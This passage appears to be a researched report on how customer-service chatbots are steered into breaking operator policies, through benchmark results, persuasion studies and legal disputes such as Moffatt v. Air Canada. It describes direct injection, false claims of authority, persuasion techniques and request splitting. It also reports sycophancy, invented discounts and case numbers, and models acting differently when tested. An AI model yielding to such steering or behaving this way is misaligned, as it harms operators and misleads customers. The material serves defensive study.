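The second row has the largest proportional error. About 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. An operator whose agent did that job would face a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt.

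The formula's estimate can also be too low, because an adaptive attacker improves with practice. An operator who knows only the single-attempt rate can use the formula for a rough estimate, but measuring repeated attempts on the actual task is much more reliable.

An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending it to many people, as in Anthropic's example of the same email sent to a thousand inboxes. With an average success rate of 0.1%, the attacker could expect one success, whether or not the attempts were independent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But the inboxes may all use the same model, so an email that works on one may work on many. Most campaigns would then achieve nothing, while a few would succeed against many victims.

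### The conversations these tests leave out

All of these injection tests measure whether an agent carries out a forbidden action or follows an unauthorised instruction. A program can often check this, for instance by testing whether a file was deleted. A conversation in which a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount is harder to score. The offer of 15% off looks like any other polite reply, and a tester has to know the shop's rules, including the unwritten ones, to recognise the mistake.

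New kinds of task can also reveal weaknesses that older tests miss. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office jobs, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and says it knows of no other benchmark that has recorded any against that model. As a security vendor, PromptArmor benefits from finding such weaknesses, but its result is a reason not to assume that a model with a very low attack success rate on one test will do as well on others.

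Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits make it less safe to assume that a model will behave the same way with real customers as it does in tests, but they were not injection tests, so they don't show that the published attack rates are too low.

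OpenAI's tests of direct attacks are closer to a shop's situation, and Astra resisted almost all of those attacks. But the father who mentioned his daughter's first camping trip wasn't trying to override anything, so tests of override attempts may include nothing like his conversation.

OpenAI also tests agents in simulated workplaces with unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, compared with 6.8% for Astra. When OpenAI gave the models a policy stating which actions needed the user's approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates are not estimates of everyday error. An explicit rule also helped in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email scenarios. However, OpenAI's results don't show how well a rule would work if a customer spent 20 friendly messages arguing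 for an exception.

Both companies test long conversations, but mainly for harmful content. OpenAI's automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic has one model play a user who follows a written persona and set of tactics, and grades the whole conversation. On election-related topics, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, handled 99.67% of single harmful requests safely, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 90% of the longer conversations. The two tests use different requests and grading, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, and they list this as something to improve.

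Anthropic also found in its audits that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5 did. In the camping shop, this could be the customer who says she manages a branch and wants the staff price. Yet Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, was almost five times as resistant to prompt injection as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. An operator who compared only injection rates could therefore choose the chatbot that is easier to fool with a false job title.

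## How ordinary conversation moves a chatbot away from its instructions

Injection tests mostly leave out customers who simply keep talking, so researchers have built separate tests for such conversations. In most of these tests, a language model plays the customer by following a written brief, while the chatbot being tested has a company policy to follow and a set of tools to use.

Many of these tests build on τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. It has 165 tasks, and a program scores each one by comparing the database's final state with the expected one, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). The policy goes into the system prompt word for word. An agent that breaks any rule in it scores zero, even if the customer gets what they asked for, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*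 (2025) explains. The later τ²-bench adds telecoms and, in the version that *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses, separates requests the agent must refuse from requests it must carry out.

Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of these tasks on the first try, according to Sierra, which develops τ-bench and builds customer-service agents. But the test's simulated customers don't plan ways around the policy.

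### When the customer has a plan

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) used 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran each task four times and counted only the runs in which the agent actually did the forbidden thing. GPT-4o did it in 42.5% of runs with τ-bench's usual customer, and in 70% with a customer who had studied the policy and planned an approach. These rates are historical, since GPT-4o is now an old model.

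The newest results come from Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*. Their simulated shop has 33 tools and 17 scenarios. In each scenario, the customer wants something that a written rule explicitly forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer without seeing the policy. It has a cover story, adapts to the agent's replies and keeps trying after a refusal. If nothing works, it accepts a solution that the policy allows. Each model is tested on nine versions of every scenario, for a total of 153 conversations.

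The table gives the share of conversations that failed. A conversation counts as a failure if the agent tries a forbidden action or leaves the database in the wrong state. This share is higher than an attack success rate would be, because it includes conversations in which the agent resisted the persuasion but then didn't provide the permitted service. The first three models have weights that anyone can download, and the others are commercial.

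| Model | Honest request | Forbidden request, no set plan | Forbidden request, planned persuasion | Planned persuasion after an unrelated honest request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.0% | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.6% | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.8% | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.4% | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
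| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.5% | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |

Planned persuasion raised the failure rate for every model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the customer for the three commercial models, the rates were about three percentage points lower and the models ranked in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive simulator.

The averages combine very different results for different rules. When a customer wanted to return something after the deadline, the three downloadable models failed in at least 89% of conversations and the three commercial models never did. In one account recovery scenario and one refund scenario, the commercial models failed every time. An operator therefore can't treat 28.2% as the chance that a customer will persuade its chatbot to break a rule. Newer models have also since succeeded the commercial ones, and simulated customers don't behave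 quite like real people.

### Training that rewards pleasing the user

One explanation for these failures is that developers train models partly on what users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

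The update added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the results of the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

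This is a company's early assessment of a release in which several things changed at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also concerns flattery and bad advice, not breaches of a business's rules. The link to a shop's discount is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the users who give the thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no reason to mark down a reply for costing the operator money.

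In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether social pressure makes models more likely to comply with requests their developers train them to refuse. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven well-known principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt, 126,000 in all. On average, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive prompts.

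| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commitment (the model has already granted an easier request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour done first) | 24% | 31% |

Praise and favours added only seven points each, so being nice to a model seems to have fairly little effect by itself. The models sometimes identified the flattery in their private reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up".

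Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% depending on their wording, even though the same three models received requests for the same six substances. That spread is larger than the effect of any principle. Some of what looks like social influence may therefore be a more general sensitivity to wording, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

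The researchers had also chosen substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This makes an effect easier to detect, but also larger than it would be for requests the models nearly always refuse. And the experiment tested jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a shop's rule against discounts is easier to argue with. It might be, because such a rule exists only in the shop's system prompt, with no safety training behind it.

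*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that newer models appear harder to sway. They probably are, but the earlier study used a smaller model without a reasoning step and an easier request, to insult the user, so the drop in the effect from 39 to 16 percentage points is not a clean measure of progress.

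Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They suggest that models learn from human writing that people defer to experts and favour their own group, and that human raters then reward cooperative answers. Their experiment shows that persuasion has an effect but doesn't test either part of this explanation.

### The system prompt's shrinking share

Suppose the camping shop's system prompt is 800 words long, a typical customer message is 50 words and a typical reply is 100. When the model answers the first message, the system prompt makes up 94% of the text in its context window. After 20 exchanges, the system prompt makes up 21%, the customer's messages 26% and the chatbot's replies 53%.

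The system prompt could plausibly lose influence as its share of the text falls. Ye and colleagues found that models treat text less as system text the further it is from the start of the context window, which is consistent with this. But a model doesn't have to weight every word equally, so a short rule can in principle keep its influence through a very long conversation.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that models become less reliable over several turns. The researchers split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When one message contained all the pieces, models kept 95% of their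 original performance, so splitting the instructions caused little of the drop.

The models kept most of their ability, with their best runs only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. They also adjusted their answers mostly in response to the first and last turns and tended to lose information from the turns in between.

These models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade them of anything. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also dispute the cause, arguing that the models misread what users mean. They reduced the loss significantly by having another program rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. If they are right, a long conversation should do less damage when everyone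 is clear about what they mean.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues came closer to testing the idea on company policy. They spread the same forbidden request over more, shorter turns, which should have raised the failure rate if conversation length mattered. The rate instead fell slightly, from 48.4% to 46.4% for Mistral Large 3 and from 36.0% to 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also sent the whole policy again just before the forbidden request. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash together, the failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

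Policy reminders had worked better on older models. Nakash and colleagues reduced violations by repeating the policy before each step, especially when they repeated only the relevant rules. But a customer with a plan and four attempts still got the chatbot to break the policy in more than 80% of tasks.

The shrinking share of the system prompt is a plausible explanation, but experiments on newer models give it rather weak support. The customers in *TACT-Bench* sent only about nine to eleven messages per conversation, though, so an effect might still appear after fifty.

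### Consistency with earlier replies

The chatbot wrote more than half the text in the invented example. If one of its replies makes an exception to a rule for the customer, a second exception is a more likely continuation than a refusal. This explanation is an inference, but several experiments have found the effect it predicts.

Commitment had the largest effect of the seven persuasion principles in the table. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, about a third of the total increase across all seven. But in the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control conversation has no earlier exchange. The persuaded model therefore had both a concession to be consistent with and a detailed answer on a related subject in its context, and the answer may have helped as much as the concession.

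Laban and Hayashi found something similar without any persuasion. Models often answered too early, made a wrong assumption, and then relied on that answer even after the user gave information that contradicted it. A chatbot that tells a customer in its second reply that a discount "should be possible" might be hard to bring back to the policy for the same reason.

In the last column of the *TACT-Bench* table, the customer first asked for something the policy allows, received it, and then asked for something unrelated and forbidden. The average failure rate across the six models rose from 39.3% to 56.3%. This rise is harder to explain as the agent staying consistent with an earlier concession, because it had conceded nothing improper.

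Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute this to trust and rapport. To check whether conversation length could explain it, they compared these conversations with others of similar length that had no honest request at the start. For Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol combined, the failure rate was 57.2% with the honest request and 39.9% without it, so length is an unlikely cause. The rise also appeared in 13 of the 17 scenarios.

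That is good evidence that a record of successful cooperation makes the next request more likely to succeed. "Trust" may not be the right word for this, because a run of granted requests also makes another granted request a likely continuation, even if the model has no opinion of the customer. Conversation history can also work in the operator's favour, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's delegation experiment.

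### Claims the model cannot check

A customer who says she manages a branch of the camping shop may be telling the truth, but the model can't verify this unless the operator has connected a tool that can look up staff. This explanation needs no experiment, because training can't enable a model to check a claim against records it can't access.

Experiments can show whether a model uses a check when it has one. Nakash and colleagues added a rule to τ-bench's shop requiring the agent to authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and gave it a tool for doing so. GPT-4o never skipped the check with the usual customer, but skipped it in 2.5% of runs with the strategic one. For Qwen2.5, an older open model, the rates were 18.3% and 31.7%. In the runs where they skipped the check, the models acted on claims they could have verified, and persuasion made this more common.

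The persuasion study is better evidence that models respond to described relationships than that they believe false identities. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from a relative. But in the published prompts these people are characters in a scene that the user describes, so the model was accepting the terms of a story rather than being deceived about who was typing.

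Customers can also misstate the rules, by mistake or on purpose. A customer may insist that the shop allowed this sort of return last year. The model can check this against a policy in its context window, but if the relevant page is in a help centre that the software didn't search, the model has only the customer's version. In τ-knowledge, Sierra's newer test, an agent may have to find a policy in a large collection of documents and then refuse a claim that contradicts it.

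### Gaps that the model fills

No system prompt can cover every question. Suppose a customer asks whether the camping shop will match a competitor's price, and neither the system prompt nor the help pages mention price matching. The model still has to reply. Many shops do match prices, so the answer to such a question is often something like "yes, within fourteen days", and the model may well tell the customer that.

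In experiments, Laban and Hayashi found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions when they could have asked. The idea that models do the same with missing business rules is an inference, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that a written approval policy reduced unauthorised transactions.

Test designers have trouble writing complete policies too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and policies that contradict themselves. Sierra has since corrected some of the tasks. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports that small ambiguities in a rule can change whether an agent's behaviour counts as a success. If specialists leave such gaps when writing a test, a small shop's system prompt will surely have more.

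Giving an agent the right documents solves only part of the problem. The τ-knowledge benchmark gives agents 698 documents to search, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try, and only about 40% when Sierra gave it the right documents. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% while searching for the documents itself.

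GPT-5.2 also completed 9.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have done so on only 0.4% of them (0.255⁴). The model must have handled some tasks dependably and failed others nearly every time. An operator whose chatbot does the same could find the questions it tends to fail by asking each common question several times before launch.

### Why filters have little to detect

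A detector can learn to recognize features of an injected command, such as an order addressed to an AI in the middle of a product review. But a father who mentions his daughter's first camping trip and asks about the price has written a normal message. Customers plead, bargain and complain to human staff every day, and shops generally want them to. Whether the father's message starts an incident depends on whether the chatbot politely declines or offers him 15% off.

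A detector that reads one message at a time may also miss a request whose parts look harmless separately. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, ran 100 scripted attempts to win unauthorised concessions in ten kinds of customer service, and found that splitting up the request was the most consistently effective of five families of technique. Airline support was the easiest target. The five models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which also graded the answers. Zhang scored only the first reply, so the study provides little evidence about long conversations, where the parts can be much further apart.

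Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a checker called Policy-Guard, a language model that reads the whole conversation along with the policy and approves or blocks each action that would change the shop's records. It reduced the average failure rate from 39.3% to 29.9%, but it also reduced the share of honest requests that succeeded from 92.7% to 85.9%.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, Policy-Guard blocked 21.6% of the proposed actions in conversations with a manipulative customer and 18.4% in conversations with an honest one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 20.7% and 20.3%. The two rates are very close for each model, even allowing for the fact that some blocked actions in honest conversations did break a rule and many actions in manipulative ones were legitimate. A second system, which used ordinary code to check each action against the records, blocked nothing in these two models' honest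 conversations and reduced the average failure rate almost as much as Policy-Guard did, to 30.9%.

Even a perfect checker couldn't tell an honest branch manager from an impostor who types the same words. But detection sometimes works when the agent does it itself. Nakash and colleagues observed that once an agent recognised bad intent or refused firmly, the attempt usually ended, but if the agent only hesitated, the customer could often succeed by raising the idea again later.

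### Persuasion or plain error

A sceptic could argue that conversation did not cause many of these failures. The chatbot may have been going to make the mistake anyway, or the operator may never have given it a clear rule, and people blame what the customer said because it is the most interesting part of the transcript. The same doubt applies to public incidents, including the discount a chatbot promised a customer in Britain and the newsroom vending machine whose stock was given away by the AI running it.

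The older airline test supports the sceptic quite well. GPT-4o broke the policy in 42.5% of runs with a customer who had no strategy, 50% with one who used emotional manipulation, and 47.5% with one who used insistent repetition. Each type of customer had 80 runs, so emotional manipulation added six violations and repetition added four. Only the customer who had studied the policy succeeded much more often, in 70% of runs. Some of the 20 tasks may also have had the faults that Princeton lists, although Nakash and colleagues checked by hand that each forbidden action was a violation.

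Results on newer models weaken the sceptic's case. Every *TACT-Bench* scenario breaks a rule that the agent had in writing, so missing instructions can't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 5.5% of honest requests, 11.8% of forbidden requests from a customer with no set plan, and 28.2% of forbidden requests made with planned persuasion. For the three commercial models, the plan added between 38% and 58% of the failures seen under planned persuasion. The rest would probably have happened without it, though not all of them were plain errors, since a customer with no set plan could still argue.

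Both explanations are therefore partly right, and a transcript alone can't show which applies to a particular case. An operator with the full records could find out by replaying the conversation with one thing changed at a time:

| Change to the replay | If the unwanted offer becomes much rarer | If it stays about as common |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the discount plainly in a new conversation | Something in the earlier conversation contributed | The chatbot makes this mistake without persuasion |
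| State the missing or unclear rule in the system prompt | Poor instructions contributed | The model isn't following a clear rule |
| Replace the personal story with neutral talk of equal length | The story contributed | Length or the request itself is more likely |
| Replace the chatbot's first concession with a polite refusal | The earlier concession contributed | The concession was probably a symptom |

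One replay of each kind would prove very little, because models vary so much between runs of the same conversation. If a plain request produces the discount in 15 of 50 replays and the father's conversation produces it in 17 of 50, his story made little difference. If the plain request produces it in 1 of 50 and his conversation in 17 of 50, he steered the chatbot, whether or not he meant to.

The replays must also use the same model, system prompt and retrieved documents as the original conversation. The model is the hardest to keep the same when another company hosts it. GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed twice within a week in April 2025, and OpenAI did not announce the first change prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle.

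## Promises chatbots made to customers and whether they bind the business

In February 2026, the owner of a small online shop in Britain asked Reddit users whether a customer could hold the shop to a discount that its chatbot had made up. Customers elsewhere have had similar disputes with an airline, a car dealership and a home-warranty company. Whether a chatbot's promise binds the business depends mostly on what the business led the customer to believe and what the customer already knew.

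### An hour of conversation and 80% off

The owner posted anonymously on 6 February in r/LegalAdviceUK, a Reddit forum for legal questions. *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, quotes the owner. The chatbot helped customers navigate the website and answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It could also record orders and contact details. It had worked well for more than six months.

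Then a customer talked to it for about an hour. By the owner's account, he got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, turned the conversation to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot offered him 25% off and later 80%, with a discount code it had invented.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's legal essay about the case, recounts that the customer placed an order of more than £8,000. The website did not accept the code, so he typed it into the order's comments with a request for the discount and paid a deposit. The owner wrote to cancel the order, and the customer threatened to sue. The owner then refunded the deposit and explained that the code was not valid. If £8,000 was the full price of the goods, honouring the discount would have cost the shop £6,400.

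The only source for this story is the owner's anonymous post and the comments under it. Hinojosa and dev.ua both rely on that post, so they don't confirm each other. Nobody has published the transcript or the customer's side, or identified the shop. The owner was asking for help in escaping the deal, which gave them a reason to describe the customer as a schemer. The story is believable, since persistent customers have talked much newer chatbots into breaking written rules in tests, but it is only the owner's account.

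If the owner's version is accurate, the customer steered the chatbot through conversation and never told it to disregard its instructions. The owner thought the chatbot was trying to impress the customer, but that is a guess. The chatbot's own first offer of 25% may have mattered more than the compliments, as earlier concessions did in the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues.

### Four promises from other businesses

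Zach Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3 was at the BMW Toronto dealership for expensive repairs in 2026 when he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. He texted with "Quinn" without knowing it was a chatbot. Quinn offered him $27,162.79 Canadian, exactly what he still owed on the car. According to The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot*, he asked for $28,000 instead, and Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable and suggested he come in that day.

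A salesperson then phoned to say that the offer was a mistake and that the dealership would pay at most $20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports the sales manager's explanation that, because of an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had treated the amount owing on the car as the amount the dealership would pay. Giacomelli had not steered it into that error, though he did raise its offer by another $837 through ordinary haggling. Todd Phillips adds in a trade magazine column, Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), that most dealers could recall dozens of times when a human employee had misjudged a car.

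Robert Brown of Utah wanted Choice Home Warranty to replace his failing air conditioner. In the company's online chat, he turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked instead for what he called the maximum payout of $3,000, so he could buy a unit himself. The reply accepted his request, and later messages said the payment was under way. When no money came, he phoned the company. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that an employee told him the chat was a week-old AI system that was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, but agreed to after a KSL reporter contacted it.

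The best-documented promise was made by Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider such requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but the airline refused. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out these facts, based on a screenshot and the parties' emails.

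In December 2023, a customer of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian dealership, noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and got it to write computer code. Other people soon joined in, mostly for fun. One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree to whatever the customer asked and gave it the words for confirming a deal, then got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, as The Decoder reports. This was a direct injection, because his message contained an explicit instruction. The dealership did not honour the offer, according to Futurism, and it soon dropped the chatbot. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* covers the incident and the site's own failed attempt to repeat the trick.

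Another user of the same chatbot, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and got it to cut the price of a Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add extras, including a weekend at a resort. The price cut alone was about 7%, which any salesperson might give, so someone who saw only the final price would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot had been steered.

| Case | What the customer did | Steering | What the chatbot promised | Outcome | Quality of the source |
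|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British online shop, 2026 | Talked for about an hour and acted impressed | Yes, by the owner's account | 80% off an order of over £8,000 | Owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit | Weak: one anonymous post, no transcript |
| BMW Toronto, 2026 | Asked to sell a car, then haggled a little | No | C$27,162.79 for the car | Dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it | Good: named customer, his texts, and the sales manager's explanation |
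| Choice Home Warranty, Utah | Turned down one offer and requested another | No, only bargaining | US$3,000 | Company refused, then paid | Fair: named customer and quoted chat, no comment from the company |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Asked an honest question | No | A partial refund after travel | Tribunal ordered C$812.02, including interest and fees | Strong: published decision with documents from both sides |
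| Chevrolet of Watsonville, 2023 | Gave the chatbot an explicit instruction | Yes, direct injection | A new car for US$1 | No sale | Fair: the user's own posts, widely reported |

The three customers who got their money had all received believable answers to sincere requests. But two of them were paid only after a reporter contacted the company, and a company that pays to end bad publicity hasn't conceded that it was legally required to pay. Reporters also rarely hear of disputes that businesses settle quietly or customers abandon, so these five cases can't show how such disputes usually end.

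Some wrong answers favour the business. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a price with a typo that more than doubled the cost per roll. When the customer questioned the price, the company's AI agent confirmed it. The company shut the agent down and corrected the price. Mitchell also describes a Facebook user who asked a support chatbot for a human agent and received an invented case number. When he asked whether the chatbot had misled him on purpose, it more or less agreed that it had, but this is poor evidence of a motive because his question suggested that answer.

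### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, up to $5,000 according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, asked for $880, the difference between the fares they had paid and the reduced fares. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result.

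Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that they had reasonably relied on it, and that their reliance had cost them money. Rivers found that the duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer, and that the airline had been negligent because it did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong, and no obligation to check each part against the others.

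Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline probably did not mean to claim this, but its argument needed some such premise, because nobody else could have been responsible for the statement. Rivers answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there, whether it comes from a chatbot or a static page.

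He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees. The published figures contain two $10 errors, one in the fares Moffatt had paid and one in what they should have paid. Both errors favoured the airline, so the damages should have been $670.88.

Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a milestone but only a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision carries little weight as precedent because Rivers decided the case on documents alone, other courts need not follow him, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the decision leaves open whether better-documented terms would have protected it. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

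Moffatt also did not steer the chatbot. They asked a question and believed a plausible answer, so the tribunal never had to consider a customer who had deliberately steered the chatbot to an answer. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract either. The British customer would have to show that he had one, because he wants the discount itself.

### Apparent authority

Suppose the camping shop hires a sales assistant and privately tells her never to give discounts. She offers a customer 10% off a tent, and he accepts. She had no actual authority to do so, but her offer may still bind the shop. By putting her behind the till, the shop led customers to believe that she could make ordinary sales on its behalf. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and the shop's private instruction makes no difference to a customer who did not know about it.

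Hinojosa argues that the same rule should cover chatbots. The operator gives the chatbot its branding and official role, and customers can't see what it has permission to do. A system prompt is much like the private instruction to the assistant. Hinojosa also thinks the business should bear the loss because it chose to use a chatbot, saves money by doing so, and can test and supervise the chatbot. If a business could disown its chatbot's promises, it would have less reason to make the chatbot accurate.

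Some businesses would object that this liability discourages them from trying new technology. Hinojosa responds that businesses have always answered for their junior employees and should not get a subsidy from customers for using software. She also opposes standard disclaimers, because they would defeat the reliance that the rule protects. The argument about incentives is persuasive for honest questions but weaker when a customer sets out to obtain an unauthorised promise, since he could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone by not doing so.

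The rule also requires that the appearance of authority come from the business's conduct. An assistant cannot give herself authority by announcing that she has it, so a chatbot's statement that it can approve discounts proves little, and what the operator set it up to do is better evidence. A customer who knows that the assistant may not give discounts cannot rely on appearances, and generally neither can one who had clear reason to suspect this and did not ask.

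Agency law developed for human agents, and a chatbot is not a legal person. Hinojosa believes the existing rule can cover chatbots without making them legal persons. A court could also avoid the difficulty by treating the chatbot's words as the business's own, as Rivers did when he compared them to a static web page.

### Offers the customer should have known were mistakes

A customer who knows that an offer is a mistake cannot accept it and then hold the seller to it. The classic English example is Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939). The sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they had meant the same price per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the parties had done the same in their earlier discussions. The judge concluded that the buyer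 must have noticed the error and could not enforce the deal.

Some judgments also apply the rule to a customer who ought to have known of the mistake, a standard that is harder to define. The rule covers errors in the terms of an offer, such as a missing zero, but a seller who misjudges what the goods are worth is usually still bound.

The 36 Group's *Final instalment of Paul Schwartfeger's 5 Days, 5 Disputes series* (August 2025) listed authority and mistake among the legal questions in disputes over contracts made by AI.

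The mistake rule is awkward to apply to chatbots because it isn't obvious who made the mistake. The British shop's owner didn't know the conversation was happening, and a chatbot has no intended price to compare with the one it typed. The most natural approach is to ask whether the customer knew that the owner did not mean to sell at that price. This is nearly the same as asking whether the customer knew the chatbot had no authority to offer it, so the same evidence would matter under either doctrine.

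The evidence varies widely between cases. Bakke knew that no dealership sells a new car for a dollar, and he had told the chatbot what to say. Fraser's price was believable, but he knew he wasn't a manager. Brown asked for what he understood to be the maximum under his contract, and the company then repeatedly confirmed that it was paying.

Giacomelli's case is harder to decide. The offer was about 36% above what the dealership said it would pay, and it matched his loan balance to the cent, which might have seemed odd to a suspicious person. But private owners often don't know what a dealer will pay, and an offer that clears the loan is convenient for both sides. He had also asked for more without having accepted the first figure, and a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. A lawyer consulted by CBC News still thought it reasonable to believe that the two sides had agreed, because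 the chatbot had arranged a meeting to complete the deal.

### The British order under both rules

If the owner's account is accurate, the customer would probably lose. A human assistant in a small shop may well have permission to discount a large order, but hardly anyone would expect her to take off 80%. The customer had spent an hour raising the discount in a conversation that began with calculations for a hypothetical order. The shop's own website then rejected the code before he paid. By then he had good reason to ask the owner whether the discount was real.

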